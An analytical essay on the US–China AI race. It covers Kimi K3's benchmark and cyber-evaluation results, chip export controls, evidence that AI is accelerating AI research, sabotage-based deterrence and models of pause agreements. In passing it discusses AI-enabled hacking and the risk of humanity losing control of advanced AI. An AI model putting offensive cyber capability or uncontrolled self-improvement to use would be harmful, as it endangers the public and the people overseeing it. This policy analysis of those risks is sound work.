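Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the reaction was much like the one to R1, with headlines such as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 counted that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

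Those were strong results, but K3 did much worse at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after its release. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

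The testers also tried K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could break into a small, badly defended network without help. These tests cover only one field, and K3's overall hacking score comes from a single benchmark. They are still good evidence that the gap had not closed, because a frontier model should not be this far behind in a field that matters so much to governments.

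Three months later Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The newest estimate of the lag is 93 days, from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026). The article doesn't name the American model that K3.1 Pro matched, so the figure deserves little weight. By the same measure Amazon took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5, so some American companies may be further behind the frontier than Moonshot is.

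EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro scores 46 or 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. That gap is probably out of date, because Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November, 18 or 19 points above K3.1 Pro.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could push past the frontier. Google sells competing models, so it has reason to draw that distinction. These rankings are consistent with his claim, since K3.1 Pro overtook one of the leading American models but not the best.

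China's lag also doesn't show how well it would do without American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies get from their own chips, staff and data from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A follower that is six months behind and depends on copying would have to slow down too, while one that is equally far behind but has its own research could catch up and pass them.

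### What the chip controls have done

The United States first imposed broad limits on AI chip sales to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips with both high processing power and fast connections to other chips, which large training runs need. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections, which it could legally sell in China until Washington tightened the rule a year later. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. R1 is weak evidence that chip controls don't work, because the original rule allowed the sale of those chips.

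Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less processing power but plenty of memory, which made it better for running models than for training them. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to permit them in return for 15% of the revenue. It had also scrapped a Biden administration rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. The next month, Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

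Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had cut his company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and pushed China into building its own chips. Huang has a financial motive to criticize the controls, since Nvidia loses money from every sale the government blocks, but he could still be right that they pushed China into building its own chips. Sacks argued similarly from inside the White House that selling China slightly inferior chips would keep Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, from taking the whole market.

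Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also doubted in August 2025 that export controls would be enough, because China could build its own chip factories or find other workarounds. His doubts are more interesting than Huang's because OpenAI competes with Chinese companies for customers and scarce chips, and so would probably gain from strict controls.

The best testimony that chip controls hold China back comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. In July 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. Liang would benefit if Washington relaxed the rules, but he probably wasn't lobbying for that, since he was speaking to a Chinese audience six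 months before most Americans had heard of him.

Chips matter less to any one model than Liang's remark might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used about 120 times as much computing to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored 147.4 and Kimi 145.1. The estimate for Grok is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot nearly matched Grok's score with far less computing. Distillation may explain part of this. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on their rivals' capabilities. But companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and the computing used to train one model doesn't show whether they have enough for that.

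The history of the lag can't show whether the controls work either. Epoch's data begin in January 2023, three months after the first rule, so they include no period without controls for comparison. China has stayed about seven months behind under the controls, but without them it might have been level with the US or about as far behind as it is now.

### The rule of November 2026

Until recently Chinese companies could avoid the import rules by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that such chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing on American chips. The limit is roughly the power of 330 Nvidia B200s, or 750 of the older H100s, the company's standard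 training chip in 2023. DeepSeek used almost three times that many chips to train V3, and today's models are much bigger.

A week later Reuters reported on the effects at two companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in November, but had not finished it. A person familiar with the work said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

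The rule can't have caused Z.AI's first delay, since it had been in force for only a week. Reuters' source attributed part of that delay to American companies' better defences against distillation. The rule's effects are still predictions from anonymous people whose companies would like it removed. Moonshot's prediction also assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows smaller amounts of computing and licences for larger amounts.

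Suppose the prediction is right, and Moonshot is the same number of months behind each time it releases a major model. Its lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. On average, the lag is three months longer than on release day if releases are six months apart, and six months longer if they are twelve months apart. Doubling the interval from six months to twelve would therefore add about three months to the average lag, and six months to the lag just before a new release. The effect would be larger if having fewer chips also made the models worse.

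China's overall lag would probably grow by less, because another Chinese company could release a better model in the meantime. Gul counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China. Z.AI has already released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as one three or four times its size. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Z.AI has also partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

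Kimi K4 will be an early test. On Moonshot's usual schedule, it would come out around January 2027. The company forecasts a mid-2027 release if it loses all its overseas computing.

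## Whether a lead of months would be enough

Every recent estimate puts China months behind the US, and even the gloomiest predictions about the November 2026 chip rule add only a few more months. Some people think a lead that short could still be decisive because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. They argue that the first country to automate this research would progress faster, and its lead would grow until no other country could catch up.

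Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and then moves at twice the follower's speed. After a year, measured in months of the follower's work, the leader has made 30 months of progress (the original six plus 24 more) and the follower has made 12. The leader passed the follower's current level nine months earlier, so the lag is nine months. But the follower needs 18 more months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader will have advanced further.

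This takes time to show up in the lag. In the example, the lag stays at exactly six months for the first six months, because the follower is still repeating progress that the leader made at the old speed. By the end of that period, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level has doubled to 12 months. Stealing the leader's weights would close the gap at once, but the leader would still advance faster if it also had more chips.

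Much depends on how long the follower stays slow. If its pace of progress doubles six months after the leader's does, the gap stops growing at 12 months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can now cover in six. The lag stays at six months throughout, but the two sides' models end up twice as far apart in ability as before.

### The evidence that research is speeding up

The best evidence on automated research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

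According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. If so, part of the acceleration depends on secrets that a rival could use.

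*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than double the research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that progress comes from better methods and more computing. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so the company needs four to nine times as much labour. Allowing for the easy ideas running out, Cotra guesses about ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally report twelve. Extrapolated naively, this compounds into superintelligence within a year.

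The acceleration may instead have come from a one-off boost that each company got at a different time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), points out that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It credits AI with most of what has happened since, but its reasons are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, the follower's rate of progress will also double later, and the lag will stay the same.

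OpenAI's data show a sharper break. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks ordinary causes could explain this, in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the gains from two years of human research and unused computing power may have arrived at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of ability show no matching break. The loss data are therefore weak evidence that AI is now driving the research,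 though OpenAI's models have plainly improved very fast.

None of this evidence is about China. Chinese companies can also use AI to do research, including American models that they pay for. If they had kept their old pace while the American frontier doubled its speed in October 2025, a lag of seven months would have grown to about ten and a half by December 2026. Recent estimates of the lag are all shorter than that. This suggests that Chinese companies have sped up too, or copied enough to keep pace. But public estimates leave out unreleased models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when those models are included.

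### What could hold a fast leader back

Automated researchers still have to wait for experiments. Cotra's calculation assumes that extra labour can at least partly make up for a shortage of chips. If it can't, a company with ten times as many researchers will mostly have more of them waiting for computers. Some experiments are also slow however capable the researcher is. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so a six-month lead gives time for at most two in a row.

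*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so it is hard to know how reassuring or alarming this finding is. A chip shortage would slow China more than the US. It would make a runaway lead less likely but do little to help China.

METR's benchmark scores on well-specified tasks don't measure how well a country can turn research into military power. An army has to buy new weapons, build them and train people to use them, and a brilliant design does not shorten all of those steps. Hacking is the main exception, because a model can do it from the data centre where it already runs.

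Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle, because a country with superintelligence would not have a decisive advantage if its rival could still destroy its cities. Some analysts worry that the leader could find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a paper by the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. That seems right for a lead of months, since a country would have to be almost certain of destroying every missile before it dared to try. Even so, Rendall et al. point out that a rival that merely fears a first strike may be quick to launch its own missiles in a crisis.

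### Whether a rival would wait

The follower might also try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a bid for an AI monopoly would invite sabotage before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

Like Aschenbrenner, they begin with automated research turning a modest lead into superintelligence and perhaps a decisive advantage. They infer that a rival would see such a project as a threat to its survival, because the leader could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it didn't. Either way, the rival has reason to stop the project.

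Hendrycks and his co-authors next argue that the rival would know about the project in time, because states already spy on AI laboratories. They also think the rival would be able to act. It could corrupt training runs through covert cyberattacks, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A government that understood this would not make the bid. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. The paper therefore opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence of the kind that the US–China commission recommended.

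The premise about timing looks the weakest. Automated research has no equivalent of a nuclear test. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, at the company's invitation, and could not say whether its research had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge the same thing from stolen messages and satellite pictures. The CIA expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, and a service that instead overestimated a rival's progress might attack a project that posed no special danger.

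*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making the dangerous activity easier to recognise. It wants states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary commercial AI, and suggests inspections that AI systems could help carry out without exposing each side's secrets. A rival's threat also doesn't have to be certain to work, since a leader that merely suspects it will lose its data centres may hold back. This is a reasonable argument about deterrence in general, but it is weaker in the hardest case, where a company hands its research to AI gradually, as companies are doing now, and no single step seems worth a war.

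Sabotage may also fail, or it may succeed and start a war. The leader could spread its work over many sites, and a cyberattack might delay it by only a few weeks. Firing missiles at American data centres would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but a country trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike first, on disputed evidence. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose building data centres far from cities to limit casualties, and agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation. They expect covert attacks to come well before missiles. But a spy with enough access to a laboratory to ruin a training run may prefer to copy the model's weights.

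### Whether to race at all

Many advocates of AI safety think that racing for a lasting lead is both futile and dangerous. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri makes this case most fully. He argues that people who would drop safety rules to beat China must hold three beliefs, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that rules slow companies down appreciably, and that reaching advanced AI first makes a country safer on balance.

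Abiri cites Stanford's figures as evidence against a durable lead. On Arena, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the US had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication, researchers who change jobs, and chip controls that pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient.

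These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Arena's zero point is arbitrary and MMLU scores bunch together near the top. Abiri's data also stop in February 2025, just before the American lead on Epoch AI's index began to widen again. Cheaper training helps the leader too. Abiri is still right that American money and chips have not produced a lead of years.

But a short lead could be enough if the contest ends while it lasts. Abiri concedes that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. He doubts it would, because he expects racing to give adversaries the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. This is a good argument against pursuing permanent dominance through ordinary competition. To answer someone who expects automated research to produce runaway progress within a year, he needs his other claim, that the winner would be unable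 to control what it had built.

Rendall and colleagues put more weight on that danger. They list three ways a race could go wrong: the US could be overtaken, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case an American sprint to beat China might prompt it to race.

The usual reply is that a lead gives the leader time to be cautious, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted one of a year or two. This is a good argument for a lead only if the leader is willing to use it up on safety checks, and a company that defends every month of its lead will never stop to do them.

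The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a leader could afford to stop. The follower in his model advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month. When the leader halts, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

For a follower that is six months behind, keeps pace, and gets four fifths of its progress from the leader, *δ* is about 0.133, *δG*/*a* is 4, and catching up takes 12 months. The follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it increasingly relies on its own slower research. A follower that is equally far behind but does all its own research at a constant speed needs only six months. These figures quantify the difference that tilmanr and Schaeffer draw between copying and home-grown progress.

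Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause but keep adding chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed. An agreement to pause therefore needs inspectors who can detect cheating faster every year. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research, it needs only 4.4 months even if it restarts at the beginning.

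Gan assumes the 12 months, taking the figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The shortening is the model's result, and its size depends on how fast computing grows. In the model, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the final milestone first. The follower's temporary lead matters only if it can use that lead for something decisive in the meantime.

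In Gan's examples, protecting secrets delays the follower slightly more than restricting chips does. Halving the rate at which methods spread adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. However, the two policies differ in strength, and Gan doesn't estimate the cost of either.

How much a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the first country to finish the race can remove the danger from the other. In Gan's scenario, an unrestrained race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A two-year mutual pause with safety research cuts that to 7% if the first country can do this, but only to 79% if the follower carries on regardless.

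Leading companies have begun to discuss limits of their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve but warned that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, from which models get much of their skill at science and coding. American companies that slowed down together would still have to decide how much of their lead over China to give up.

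### Adoption instead of invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks the contest to invent the best model is mostly the wrong one to watch. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen by using general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, which takes decades. He thinks the most important factor is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can fit the new technology to thousands of different businesses, and that a few brilliant laboratories matter much less.

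Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery, even though France trained better scientists. Before the First World War, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. American universities trained mechanical engineers in large numbers while Europe still did the best science. Japan took over much of the world's consumer electronics and memory-chip production in the 1970s and 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding argues, because American companies adopted computers more widely and had more people trained in software.

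On this view, it hardly matters whether the lead is three months or nine, because adoption takes decades. Some ways of protecting the lead would also slow adoption at home. Keeping the best models off the market, for example, would stop distillation, but it would also keep American businesses from using them. Ding's evidence comes from three cases, in which the countries differed in many other ways. It also concerns long-run economic power, so it is little help in judging the chance of a sudden military advantage.

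AI could break the pattern if it did the work of adoption itself. Adoption has been slow largely because skilled people are scarce, and a model that could do an engineer's work would remove that shortage. The pattern could also fail if a country could use AI decisively from a few data centres, for example by disabling its rival's networks, without first changing its economy. A third possibility is that automated research opens a gap of many years and the leader refuses to sell its models, so the follower can neither buy the technology nor copy it. This requires fast adoption only in AI research, where the people who build the new tools also use them.
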